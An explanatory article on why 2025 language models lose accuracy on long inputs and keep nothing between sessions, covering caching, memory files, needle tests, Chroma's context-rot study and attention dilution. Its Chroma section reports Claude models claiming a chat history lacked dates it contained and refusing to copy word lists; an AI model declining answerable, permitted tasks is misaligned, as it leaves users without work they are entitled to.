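# Memory limits of 2025 AI models: long inputs, recall between sessions and multi-week projects

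## How a language model holds information, and where it runs out

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. By 2025 companies sold these models as chat assistants and also as agents, in which software runs the model in a loop, with tools such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. A chat might last ten minutes, but an agent's task can run for days, and its success then depends on whether what the model found on the first day still affects what it does on the fifth. The models of 2025 had two well-documented weaknesses that made this difficult. Their accuracy fell as the input grew, often long before it reached the developer's advertised maximum, and they kept nothing from one session (a single continuous run or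 conversation) to the next unless other software carried it over.

### Weights and context

A model holds information in two places. One is its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. A model draws on its weights when it names the capital of France without a document to consult. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information the weights can hold in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained small models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so the models could reproduce only what they had memorized. Storage in GPT-type models levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (here, a single weight).

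The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the same storage per parameter to larger models is a guess. If it holds, a model with 70 billion parameters can store about 32 gigabytes. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel puts the training text of Llama 3, Meta's model family, at 15 trillion tokens. That would leave less than a fiftieth of a bit of storage for each token, so the model could keep most of the text only as general patterns.

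The other place is the context, the text the model has as input when it writes. The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once, counting both its input and what it has written so far. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, lists what uses up the window: the operator's standing instructions, every message, documents and images, tool descriptions, tool results, and the reasoning the model writes before its answer. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 96,000 words, which *A Diary It Rereads Every Time* (Bryson, 2026) equates to roughly a long novel. Anthropic's main models of late 2026 have windows of a million tokens.

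### One conversation, request by request

The model keeps no context between requests. A chat feels continuous because the harness, the software around the model, sends the whole conversation again with each new message. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the user's first message, "Hello, Claude", makes a request of 12 tokens, and the model replies with a six-token greeting. The user then asks for a description of language models. This second request contains the first message, the greeting and the new question, 30 tokens in all, and the answer is 309 tokens long. A third request would therefore contain about 340 tokens before adding the user's new message.

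The model does not check this history. A developer can write the model's earlier replies by hand, as Anthropic does in its example, and the model will answer as if it had produced them. *A model remembers nothing* (Batitskaia, 2026) opens with this trick. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same design for the GPT models, where each request is "independent and stateless". OpenAI will also store a conversation on its servers so that the developer sends only the new message, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input with every request.

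The cost of a chat therefore grows faster than its length. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the transcript is 100,000 tokens long after 100 turns, but the model has processed about five million in total because each request includes the whole transcript so far. The first request contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000, and so on.

### Attention, and what caching saves

Models use attention to relate one part of the context to another. Text passes through a stack of layers, and in each layer the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the matches into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. Each layer has several parts called heads, which make separate mixes in parallel. The model generates each new token from these mixes.

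Some attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and pick out the word that followed it. Batitskaia recorded one in a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Given the input "Mary had a little lamb. Dad read the paper. Mary had a little", the model gave "lamb" an 85% chance of coming next. The head, in the twelfth layer, put 98% of its attention on the "lamb" in the first sentence.

In principle, a model can directly access any token in its window, however far back. Many newer designs limit this access to save computation and memory. In the Qwen model, 18 of the 24 layers use a less demanding method that computes no weights between pairs of tokens, and Bryson reports that in Google's Gemma 3, five of every six layers can access only the last 1,024 tokens. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons, and the keys and values need storage. Bryson calculates that the largest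 Llama 3 model needs half a megabyte per token, or 66 gigabytes for a full window of 128,000 tokens. That is most of the memory on an 80-gigabyte chip, so a provider can hardly keep the keys and values ready for every idle chat.

With prompt caching, the provider temporarily saves the keys and values for the opening part of a request. If the next request opens with exactly the same text, the model reuses them and processes only the new text, which in a chat is the last answer and the latest question. Anthropic keeps an entry for five minutes by default and renews it with each use, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. OpenAI keeps one for at least 30 minutes on its recent models. In OpenAI's price example, processing the same opening text in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, compared with ten times as much without a cache. At those rates, the input bill for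 the 100-turn chat above would fall by a factor of about eight.

Caching only saves money and time. Cached text takes up as much of the context window as uncached text, and the model loses no information when a cache expires, because the next request includes the full text anyway.

### How far the comparison with working memory holds

Anthropic describes the context window as a "working memory" for the model. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, made the same comparison in the interview with Patel and called knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" of the training text. Karpathy said that a model's answers about a book are often roughly right, and that they get much better if the user pastes in the chapter. Patel put the difference at about 35 million times for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, in which the weights have 0.07 bits for each token of training text and each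 token in the context adds 320 kilobytes of keys and values. The ratio is loose because the 0.07 bits count all the storage in the weights, about four times what Morris and colleagues found models could fill, and the 320 kilobytes are the size of the intermediate results for a token that a text file stores in a few bytes.

Like human working memory, the context is limited, directly available, and gone when the task is over. But people keep only a handful of items in working memory, while a model's context can hold a whole novel word for word. A more serious difference is that someone who spends a week on a problem learns something from it, because part of what passed through working memory settles into long-term memory. In a language model in ordinary use, nothing moves from the context into the weights. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, meaning lasting improvement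 from experience after release. In 2025, Karpathy named its absence as one reason agents could not yet do the work of an employee or intern.

### Compaction, memory files and search

Information needed after the window fills up or the session ends must therefore be stored outside the model and loaded back into the window later. Developers have three main ways to do this.

Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter version, typically a summary, so that work can continue in the same window. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer it as an automatic service. The model loses access to any detail the summary omits unless a copy exists elsewhere. Compaction also changes the opening text of the next request, so the cache no longer matches from that point on.

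A memory file holds notes that an agent writes outside its context and can read later. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps one called MEMORY.md. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* shows that the harness loads the file's first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes when a session starts. Such notes can last for years, but the agent has to judge while it works what a later session will need. A line beyond the cut-off helps only if something leads the agent to open the file.

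Search leaves the stored text whole and fetches pieces of it when needed. OpenAI lists keyword search, database queries and semantic search, which matches passages by meaning instead of wording, as ways to do this. Nobody has to decide in advance what to discard, but the model can't use a passage that the search fails to return.

Long-running agents often need more than one of these techniques. Anthropic gives the example of a research agent that reads a collection of documents over several sessions. The harness clears old document text from the window, because the agent can fetch it again, and compacts long stretches of analysis. Findings that later sessions will need go into memory.

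### The needle test

This machinery would matter less if models could use a very long window reliably, and for a while they seemed able to. In November 2023 Greg Kamradt published *Needle In A Haystack*, code for a simple test. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. The haystack was a set of essays by the investor Paul Graham, and the best-known needle recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, San Francisco, on a sunny day. Repeating the test with haystacks of different lengths and needles at different depths gives a grid of scores.

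In Kamradt's grid for the 128,000-token version of GPT-4, *LLM Context Length Testing*, most cells read 100%, but a minority were lower, several of them zero. A user of OpenAI's forum then ran a smaller version of the test, *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, in which the model found the needle every time in inputs of 60,000 to 120,000 tokens. Developers soon reported perfect or near-perfect grids for their newest models. By March 2024 the test was among the most popular and most cited of its kind, as Gola (2024) noted in *Multi Needle in a Haystack*. Many people took the scores to mean that models handled long input as well as short. Chroma's *Context Rot* later tested that assumption.

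The scores could not support that. A sentence about sandwiches stands out among essays on start-ups, the question repeats that sentence's key words, and the model only has to copy one fact. This is close to the word-matching that the head in the "Mary" example does almost perfectly. As early as 2024, Gola found that retrieval got worse as the number of needles increased.

### "Lost in the Middle"

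*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) had presented a harder test four months before Kamradt's. It used 2,655 real questions that people had typed into Google and gave the model 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages with each. One passage contained the answer. The others were distractors, passages that resemble an answer but do not contain it, and a search system had picked the most relevant ones it could find. The team then moved the answer passage from the front of the pile towards the back, keeping the question and the set of passages the same. With 20 passages, the percentage of correct answers was as follows.

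| Model | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Answer passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse when the answer was in the tenth of 20 passages than when it was given no passages at all. The passages together averaged fewer than 3,000 tokens, so they fit easily in the model's window of about 4,000. A version of the model with a 16,000-token window scored almost the same at every answer position, so the larger window did not help it use the text better.

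The answer's position affected GPT-3.5-Turbo much more than Claude-1.3, whose scores moved by only about four points with position. Claude-1.3 lost 16 to 20 points when the other passages were present, wherever the answer stood. The U-shaped curve therefore accounts for only part of the drop in scores, and for some models the smaller part.

Liu and colleagues tested several explanations for the curve. Random distractors raised the scores, but models still had trouble using the whole input, and shuffling the passages did not remove the curve. A second test removed natural language by asking the model to return the random identifier paired with a given one in a list of up to 300 pairs. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, while GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) dropped to 45.6% at its worst. Putting the question before the list as well as after it raised that to 100%. The model can attend only to earlier text,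 so a question that comes last cannot influence how it processes the list. The same change barely helped with the Wikipedia passages, where the model must also work out the answer once it finds the right passage.

Psychologists have found a similar curve in people, who best recall the first and last items of a list. Liu and colleagues thought the curve was perhaps surprising in a language model, because attention can technically retrieve any token in the context equally well.

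Those figures are now out of date, and the U-shaped pattern may be too. *HELMET* (2024) repeated the test with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the most recent text. On long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the very start. Length remains a problem. Anthropic still tells developers, in its documentation for the million-token models of late 2026, that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot.

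## Chroma's test of eighteen models on growing inputs

The term "context rot" comes from a complaint posted in June 2025 by Workaccount2, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News. The user wrote that models "poison their own context" and that their output gets worse quickly as a session grows, especially if it contains distractions and dead ends. With Google's Gemini 2.5, the user saw the first signs at around 100,000 tokens, even when the context was good. To work around this, the user summarized sessions by hand and started a new session from each summary. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, reposted the comment on June 18 as the origin of the term.

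Other programmers had run into trouble much earlier in a session. In January 2025 Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding tool aider, wrote that every model seemed to get confused when given more than 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. It is hard to tell from such reports what goes wrong. A coding session that has reached 100,000 tokens may also contain failed attempts and several versions of the same file, and the remaining bug may be the hardest one.

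### A needle test without matching words

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced a more controlled test. It removed the word-matching that made Kamradt's needle test easy by using needles and questions with almost no words in common. For example, one question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a sentence about Yuki living next to the Kiasma museum. The model can't find that sentence by matching words and has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

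The team tested 13 models with advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens. It measured each model's base score on texts of up to 1,000 tokens, then lengthened the texts to 32,000. At that length, 11 of the 13 scored less than half of their base score. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 87.6% to 29.8%. GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its base score only up to 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth of its window. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also scored lower on longer texts. On the ten hardest question-needle pairs, OpenAI's o1 fell from 99.9% to 31.1%.

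Modarressi and colleagues also tested whether the missing word overlap caused the decline. Scores recovered when they restored some matching words, and fell further when they put the question's key word into an irrelevant sentence. Small open models also decline. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B drops from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B from 30.6% to 4.0%. The paper's proposed remedy raises Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, but the score still falls by about half between the two lengths.

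### Chroma's needle tests

On July 14, 2025, Chroma, a company that makes software for searching text by meaning, published a report by Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber. They objected that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs require outside knowledge, so the test measures knowledge and search together. They also thought that sorting questions by whether they share words with the answer was too crude.

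The work began when Chroma was studying how a coding agent fixed bugs in real software and saw it make odd choices late in its runs, such as repeating a mistake or losing important information from earlier. The team decided to test length directly, keeping the task the same and changing only the amount of text around it. It tested 18 models: five from Anthropic, seven from OpenAI, three from Google and three from Alibaba, though it could not use every model in every experiment.

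The needle tests used either research papers or Paul Graham's essays as haystacks. Each setting covered eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. The tests came to 194,480 requests, of which models refused 69. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, using instructions the team had adjusted until the model agreed with human graders on more than 99% of a sample of about 500.

The question for the essays was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The team wrote eight needles that answered it, some in nearly the same words and some less directly. It measured how close each needle was to the question with embedding models, which turn texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths as vectors) is 1 when they point in the same direction. Averaged over five embedding models,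 the needles' similarity to the question ranged from 0.445 to 0.775.

In short inputs, the better models answered correctly even with the needles least similar to the question. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster for these needles than for those more similar to the question. The same needles and questions had worked in short inputs, so the decline can't be due to the questions being too hard.

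The needle's position made no notable difference to accuracy. *Lost in the Middle* found that accuracy was highest when the answer was near the start or end of the input, but it tested older models and surrounded the answer with distractors. Chroma also limits its finding to this particular needle task.

### Four sentences that almost answer the question

For the distractor test, Chroma kept one of the closest needles, which models found easily at most lengths, and wrote four sentences that resemble it.

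| Sentence | Source of the advice | Advice | Why it does not answer the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | College classmate | Write every week | (It does) |
| Distractor 1 | College professor | Write every day | Wrong person |
| Distractor 2 | College classmate | Write each essay in five styles | The worst advice, not the best |
| Distractor 3 | Classmate | Write each essay in three styles | This was in high school |
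| Distractor 4 | College classmate | Write each essay in four styles | The writer no longer thinks so |

Adding one distractor at a random place in the input lowered accuracy, and adding all four lowered it further. The drop grew as the input got longer. With this needle hidden among research papers, the high-school sentence lowered accuracy the most, and wrong answers most often repeated either that sentence or the one about the worst advice.

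Wording may be part of the reason. Both of these sentences repeat the question's phrase "advice I got", while the needle has "tip I received". But the sentence the writer takes back repeats even more of the question and misled models less often, so wording can't explain everything.

*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) gives a better idea of how much such text matters. Its experiments had three open models answer questions from 128,000-token inputs with varying shares of hard distractors. Accuracy dropped steeply with the first 10% of distractors and only slightly after that. If this holds more widely, a search system that removes half of the distractors from a long input will gain little, because the remaining half does nearly as much harm as the full set.

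*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) goes further, arguing that competing text causes nearly all the loss of accuracy in simple retrieval. The task was to recall a made-up fact, such as the secret code of the river. When the rest of the text was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept at least 96% accuracy up to 32,000 tokens. When the rest was other statements about secret codes, accuracy was 11% to 21% between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens.

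The contrast is not clear-cut. Most of the loss came from statements that gave a different code for the same river. A text with two codes for one river has no single right answer, so even a careful human reader would have to guess. Chroma's distractors are easier to rule out because each contains a detail that disqualifies it. Liu's result with neutral filler is more informative, though it comes from one artificial task and from models far smaller than those Chroma tested.

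Liu also points out a weakness in Chroma's design, which is that Chroma, like earlier researchers, varied length and content together. Chroma checked that the essays contained no other answer to its question, but it chose writing advice as the topic because Graham often writes about it. A longer haystack therefore held more sentences on the needle's subject, so the added text was not neutral padding.

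Chroma's results partly support this. In the essays, models were much better at finding needles about research papers than needles about writing, and the best models hardly declined with length. In the haystack of research papers, however, whether the needle fitted the subject made almost no difference. Chroma says two subjects are too few for a general conclusion.

### Shuffled text

The team then shuffled the sentences of the haystack at random. Averaged over the settings, all 18 models did better with the shuffled text, although a later account from Chroma calls the improvement slight. The team had expected shuffling to make the task harder, because a sentence about a college classmate should stand out in a coherent essay and blend in among disconnected sentences.

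Chroma has no explanation for the shuffling result or for the general decline with length. It suggests that a text's structure may affect how attention spreads over it, but it did not examine any model's internals. The order of whole documents also matters, though the effect varies by model. In *Haystack Engineering* (2025), the Gemma 3 models and the long-context versions of Qwen2.5 did better when a search system had ranked the documents than when the order was random, and the advantage grew with the size of the input. Some other models did worse with ranked documents. The shuffling result is therefore hard to turn into advice, and a shuffled document would be useless for most purposes anyway.

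### Copying a list of repeated words

Chroma's oldest experiment tests whether a model can copy a list of words exactly, which requires no search for an answer. The list repeats a word such as "apple", with a single "apples" somewhere in it. The team used seven word pairs and lists of 25 to 10,000 words, with 1,090 variants for each pair. It scored the copies by Levenshtein distance, adjusted for length. This distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another.

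Every model got worse as the list grew. Many kept writing the repeated word until they reached their output limit, and others stopped early. Gemini models produced words that were not in the list, typically starting at 500 to 750 words. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B stopped copying "golden" and wrote that it needed to chill out and might go to the beach. In this test, models placed the odd word correctly most often when it came near the start.

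Claude Opus 4 refused the task 2.89% of the time, in some cases because it might be reproducing copyrighted text, and GPT-4.1 refused 2.55% of the time. Chroma left these refusals out of the scores and dropped GPT-3.5 Turbo because a content filter blocked about 60% of its answers.

A one-line program does this task perfectly, but the models' failures may not be due to input length alone. The output grows with the input and also takes up context, and the text is extremely repetitive, which makes copying harder in itself. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found that leading models copy random strings of letters almost flawlessly but often fail on long runs of the same letter. Given 300 identical letters to copy, a Qwen3.5 model might write too many, stop too soon or return nothing.

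*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of this experiment on 2026 models. The team gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro strings made of two symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 symbols long, and counted only perfect copies. All three models failed on a substantial share of the strings, and their accuracy fell on longer ones, often to well below 50%. They also struggled to convert a few hundred measurements into a Python list, a task closer to what a user might want. Accuracy also fell when the team kept the length at 1,000 symbols and made the strings more repetitive. Length and repetition therefore both reduce accuracy, and Chroma's lists increase the two together.

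Wen and colleagues think models keep their place partly by matching the last few symbols they wrote with the same symbols in the input, much as the attention head in the "Mary" example does. In a repetitive string, those symbols occur in many places, so the model loses track of which one it had reached.

Chroma has stressed that its results describe the models of July 2025 and that more training may well make later ones steadier. But when Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to copy strings, it still failed. A much smaller model of their own, which encoded positions differently and had the same fine-tuning, copied even highly repetitive strings almost perfectly. An agent can often avoid the problem by copying a file with a command instead of writing it out token by token.

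### Answering from a long chat history

The experiment closest to everyday memory uses LongMemEval, a set of questions about past conversations between a user and a chat assistant. Chroma chose questions that involve time, draw on several sessions, or ask about facts that had changed since the user first mentioned them. It removed 38 that were ambiguous or unanswerable, leaving 306.

Each model answered every question twice, once with the full chat history (about 113,000 tokens on average) and once with only the parts needed for the answer (about 300 tokens). Every model did clearly better with the short version. This comparison directly tests the simplest way to give an assistant a memory, which is to paste everything the user has said into the context window.

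The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer. One question was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of tomato saplings. The correct answer was six, or seven counting the last day. Claude Sonnet 4, without its reasoning mode, replied that the chat history did not give the dates, although it did.

The same difference had appeared in the needle test with four distractors. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models often gave a distractor's advice with full confidence. Chroma attributes this to caution under ambiguity but doesn't explain where the caution comes from. It most likely comes from the later stage of training, in which developers reward some kinds of answer over others. If a developer penalizes wrong answers more heavily than "I don't know", the model will learn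 to answer only when the evidence is strong. A short text provides strong enough evidence for either kind of model to answer, but when a long or misleading text weakens that evidence, the cautious model abstains and the other guesses.

Chroma scores both abstentions and wrong answers as failures, so comparisons between models can be misleading. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did worse on the full histories than older Claude models, which Chroma attributes to their caution. They may not have been worse at finding the facts. An abstention is also safer for the user than a wrong answer, because it shows that something has gone wrong.

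Reasoning modes improved results on both versions of the test, but a gap remained between the versions. Reasoning also changed which questions were hardest, from those about time, which often need some arithmetic with dates, to those that combine several sessions. Reasoning models did better on other tests of the period. OpenAI's o3 scored 100% with 128,000 tokens on Fiction.live, a test of understanding long stories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*.

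The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results* points out that Chroma has a commercial interest in the result, since it benefits when models need help finding information. Chroma published its code and data, so others can check the measurements. The more serious problem is that the 300-token versions show only how well a model does after a perfect search, because Chroma made them from the labels that came with the questions, with corrections by hand. A real search system will miss some of the relevant passages and return some misleading ones, and Chroma didn't test how much of the advantage would remain.

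The long version also has more than 370 times as much text as the short one, and the model has to find the relevant parts before it can reason about them. Chroma notes both differences, but readers cannot tell from its scores how much each one lowers performance.

Chroma expected the decline to be even steeper in real applications, where a model has to combine information over many steps. When an agent gets worse late in its run, the long context may be the cause, but the agent may also have reached the hard part of the job. *ProgramDistill* (2026) compares the two explanations for nine models on software tasks that required increasing numbers of interdependent repairs. Scores fell as the number of repairs rose, even among runs with contexts of similar length. Beyond four levels of repairs, scores kept falling although the contexts hardly grew.

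## An experiment that separates length from search

Chroma's chat-history test did not show how much of its models' failure came from search and how much from reasoning. In October 2025, Du, Tian and colleagues addressed that question in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They made the search as easy as possible, checked that the model could do it, and then measured whether it still solved the problem.

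They also used the same problems at every length. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (Wang, Min and Zou, 2026) lacks this control. It reports that Qwen2.5-7B's reading scores almost halve once the text fills 40% to 50% of the window, but its short samples came mostly from one set of questions and its long ones from another, so the questions changed along with the length.

### One problem in two pieces

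Du and colleagues split each problem into evidence and a question and put filler between them. The evidence contained everything needed to answer the question. It was in one piece at the start of the input, where models usually find information most easily.

The experiment used four tasks. In one, written for this study, the model had to add the values of three variables from a list of 50. The others came from well-known tests: GSM8K (school mathematics, here with worked steps included in the evidence), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and HumanEval (short programming problems). In MMLU, the problem came before the filler and the four options came after it.

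The recitation check required the model to copy the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference counted as a failure. This is a much stricter test of search than finding a needle. However, the check was a separate run, so a perfect copy shows that the model can reach the evidence, but not that it used that access well when prompted for the answer straight away.

### Essays, blank spaces and hidden tokens

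With Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, the same number as without filler. Its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%, where guessing would give 25%. On the sums, its accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, although it could still recite 83% of the problems. Mistral-7B, the other open model, solved 34.8% of the programming problems without filler and none at 30,000 tokens, although it could still recite 91% of them. The recitation check failed only for Mistral on MMLU, where recitation fell by 28.9 points at the longest setting, so its loss of accuracy there may be partly a search failure.

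Essays can distract a model, so the team replaced them with blank spaces. One example sets x1 = 100 and x2 = x1, and asks for x3 if x3 = x2 + 46. Without filler, the model answers 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it restates the conditions correctly, works out that x2 is 100, and writes down x3 = x2 + 46. But a few lines after writing the value of x2, it concludes that it can't find x3 because it doesn't have that value.

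Finally, the team masked the filler, so the model gave it no attention and processed only the evidence and the question. The masked tokens still count towards position, so the question is as far from the evidence as before. The table shows how many points each model lost with 30,000 tokens of filler. In the "spaces first" column, the spaces come before the evidence, so the evidence is right next to the question.

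| Model and task | Score without filler (%) | Essays | Spaces between | Spaces first | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96–97 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 86–88 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral, sums | 66–68 | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 64–71 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
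| Mistral, MMLU | 54 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 35 | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

The team ran each experiment once, and some of the numbers are noisy. For example, Llama's masked loss on the sums was 70 points at 26,250 tokens but 50 at 30,000. Still, every cell shows a loss, and many of the losses are far too large to be chance.

### Larger models lost much less

Du and colleagues also tested three closed models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude model identified as 3.5 in their table but 3.7 Sonnet in their text. They used only blank spaces as filler in these tests. They skipped the recitation check because the models sometimes refused to recite.

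With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval, 1.0 on MMLU and nothing on the sums. Gemini also kept its perfect score on the sums, but lost 3.9 points on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval, and gained 6.2 on GSM8K. Claude lost 6.0 points on GSM8K.

Claude's rows for the sums and for HumanEval are identical, and the appendix doesn't show which is right because it gives detailed results only for the open models. Both rows start at 90.2%, which is 148 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so the numbers probably belong to HumanEval. Claude would then have lost 4.8 points on HumanEval, and its result on the sums would be unknown.

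On MMLU, Claude fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below what guessing would give, which worse reasoning alone should not cause. It probably often failed to choose a valid option, perhaps because the input looked broken, but the paper doesn't include its answers. Otherwise, no closed model lost more than 11 points at any length, so the range in the paper's abstract, 13.9% to 85%, is a poor guide to how much the closed models declined.

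### Diluted attention

One common explanation for such losses is that attention spreads too thin. To turn match scores into proportions, a model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose that one relevant token scores d higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens, which all score the same. The common part of the scores cancels, and the relevant token's share of the attention is

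e^d / (e^d + n − 1).

With d = 8, e^d is about 2,981. The relevant token gets a share of 0.75 when n is 1,000, 0.23 when n is 10,000 and 0.03 when n is 100,000. To keep the share at 0.75 in the longest text, d would have to rise to about 12.6. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), Bansal, Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the lead needed to hold a given share grows with the logarithm of the length.

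This describes a single simplified attention head, and a real model has many. Most tokens in a long text also score far below the relevant one, so they take little attention even in large numbers. A few tokens with scores close to the relevant one's matter much more. A single token that scores as high as the relevant one cuts the relevant token's share of attention to half or less, however short the text is. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) distinguishes failures caused by the gradual build-up of many weak distractors from those caused by a single distractor that outscores the relevant token.

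Measurements on small models support this view. In the tests with secret codes, Liu recorded how much attention certain heads gave to the sentence with the right code. They gave it 51% to 77% of their attention in short inputs, but 17% to 31% when statements about other codes filled the text. The logarithm of that share accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while the logarithm of the length accounted for 2% to 8%. These are correlations, since Liu did not change the attention directly.

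*LongGuard* (2026), a study of safety filters (models that look for unsafe passages in a text), comes closer to an intervention. Adding filler drew attention away from the unsafe passage, but an unsafe passage repeated throughout the text got more attention at 32,000 tokens than at about 250. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports a training method that also shifted attention, raising the share on the content of a 4,096-token sample from 13.5% to 41.4%.

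If dilution is the problem, letting the model reason for longer won't reliably help, because each new token draws on the evidence through the same attention. Bansal and colleagues found this with Qwen3 models that had to find one faulty line in up to 10,000 lines of code. Reasoning raised scores on short inputs but added almost nothing on long ones. Briefly training the model on the input itself did help. This training adjusted only the weights that produce the queries, and it raised Qwen3-4B's average scores by 12.6 and 14.1 points on two collections of long-text tasks.

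Du's masked runs count against the proposal in *Long Context, Less Focus* (2026) that dilution is a unified explanation for the decline on long inputs. Masked tokens drop out of the total, so n is the same as in the short version and the formula predicts no loss, but Llama still lost 50 points on the sums. Dilution can't explain that loss, though it may well explain part of the extra 35 points lost with the essays.

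### Distance and position

The evidence is still far from the question in the masked runs. This distance matters for some tasks. Moving the evidence next to the question cut Llama's loss on the sums from 48 points to 20, but made almost no difference on MMLU.

Llama and most other open models represent position with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with some pairs rotating faster than others. The match between a query and a key then depends on their content and the distance between them, but not on their absolute positions in the text.

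Hidden filler placed before the evidence would therefore change almost nothing, because the distances between visible tokens would be the same as in the short version. This means the masked experiment measures the effect of distance. The "spaces first" experiment holds distance constant, but its spaces are visible and can draw attention. In a model of this kind, length can do harm only through the tokens the model attends to or the distances they create, so the paper's phrase "context length alone" is too strong.

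An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* that distance hurts performance because training data contains too few pairs of tokens that are far apart. A text of L tokens has L − 1 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair at the longest possible distance. Even if every training text filled the window, the longest quarter of distances would account for only a sixteenth of all pairs, and most texts are shorter. In a common training collection cut to 2,048 tokens, distances of 1,536 or more accounted for less than 5% of pairs.

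An and colleagues trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters, one with a window of 2,048 tokens and one with 4,096, and tracked the longest input in which each could find two of four needles. Despite their different windows, both reached 1,280 tokens after training had included that distance about 100 billion times. The team then changed existing models so that they treated distant tokens as if they were closer, at distances that were more common in training. This raised the scores of large Llama and Qwen models by more than 10 points on two long-text tests without any retraining, which is good evidence that unfamiliar distances had been limiting their performance.

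Du and colleagues cite this work to explain their own results, including the steadier scores of the closed models. That explanation fits the masked runs better than dilution does, but not perfectly. Llama lost 11.3 points on MMLU with only 3,750 masked tokens, but An's team saw Llama struggle with needles mainly at distances beyond 90,000 tokens. A distance of a few thousand tokens can hardly be rare for a model with a 128,000-token window.

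RoPE may cause trouble even at familiar distances. Two members of Du's team studied this in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026). With settings typical of Llama 3, the fastest pair of numbers makes more than 5,200 full turns over 32,768 tokens, and the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn. Fast pairs help the model tell neighbouring positions apart, but over long distances they act like noise in the match scores. This noise can reverse a preference, so that a query about a country matches "France" better than "chair" at one distance and worse at another. Slowing or weakening the fast pairs makes preferences steadier but makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart.

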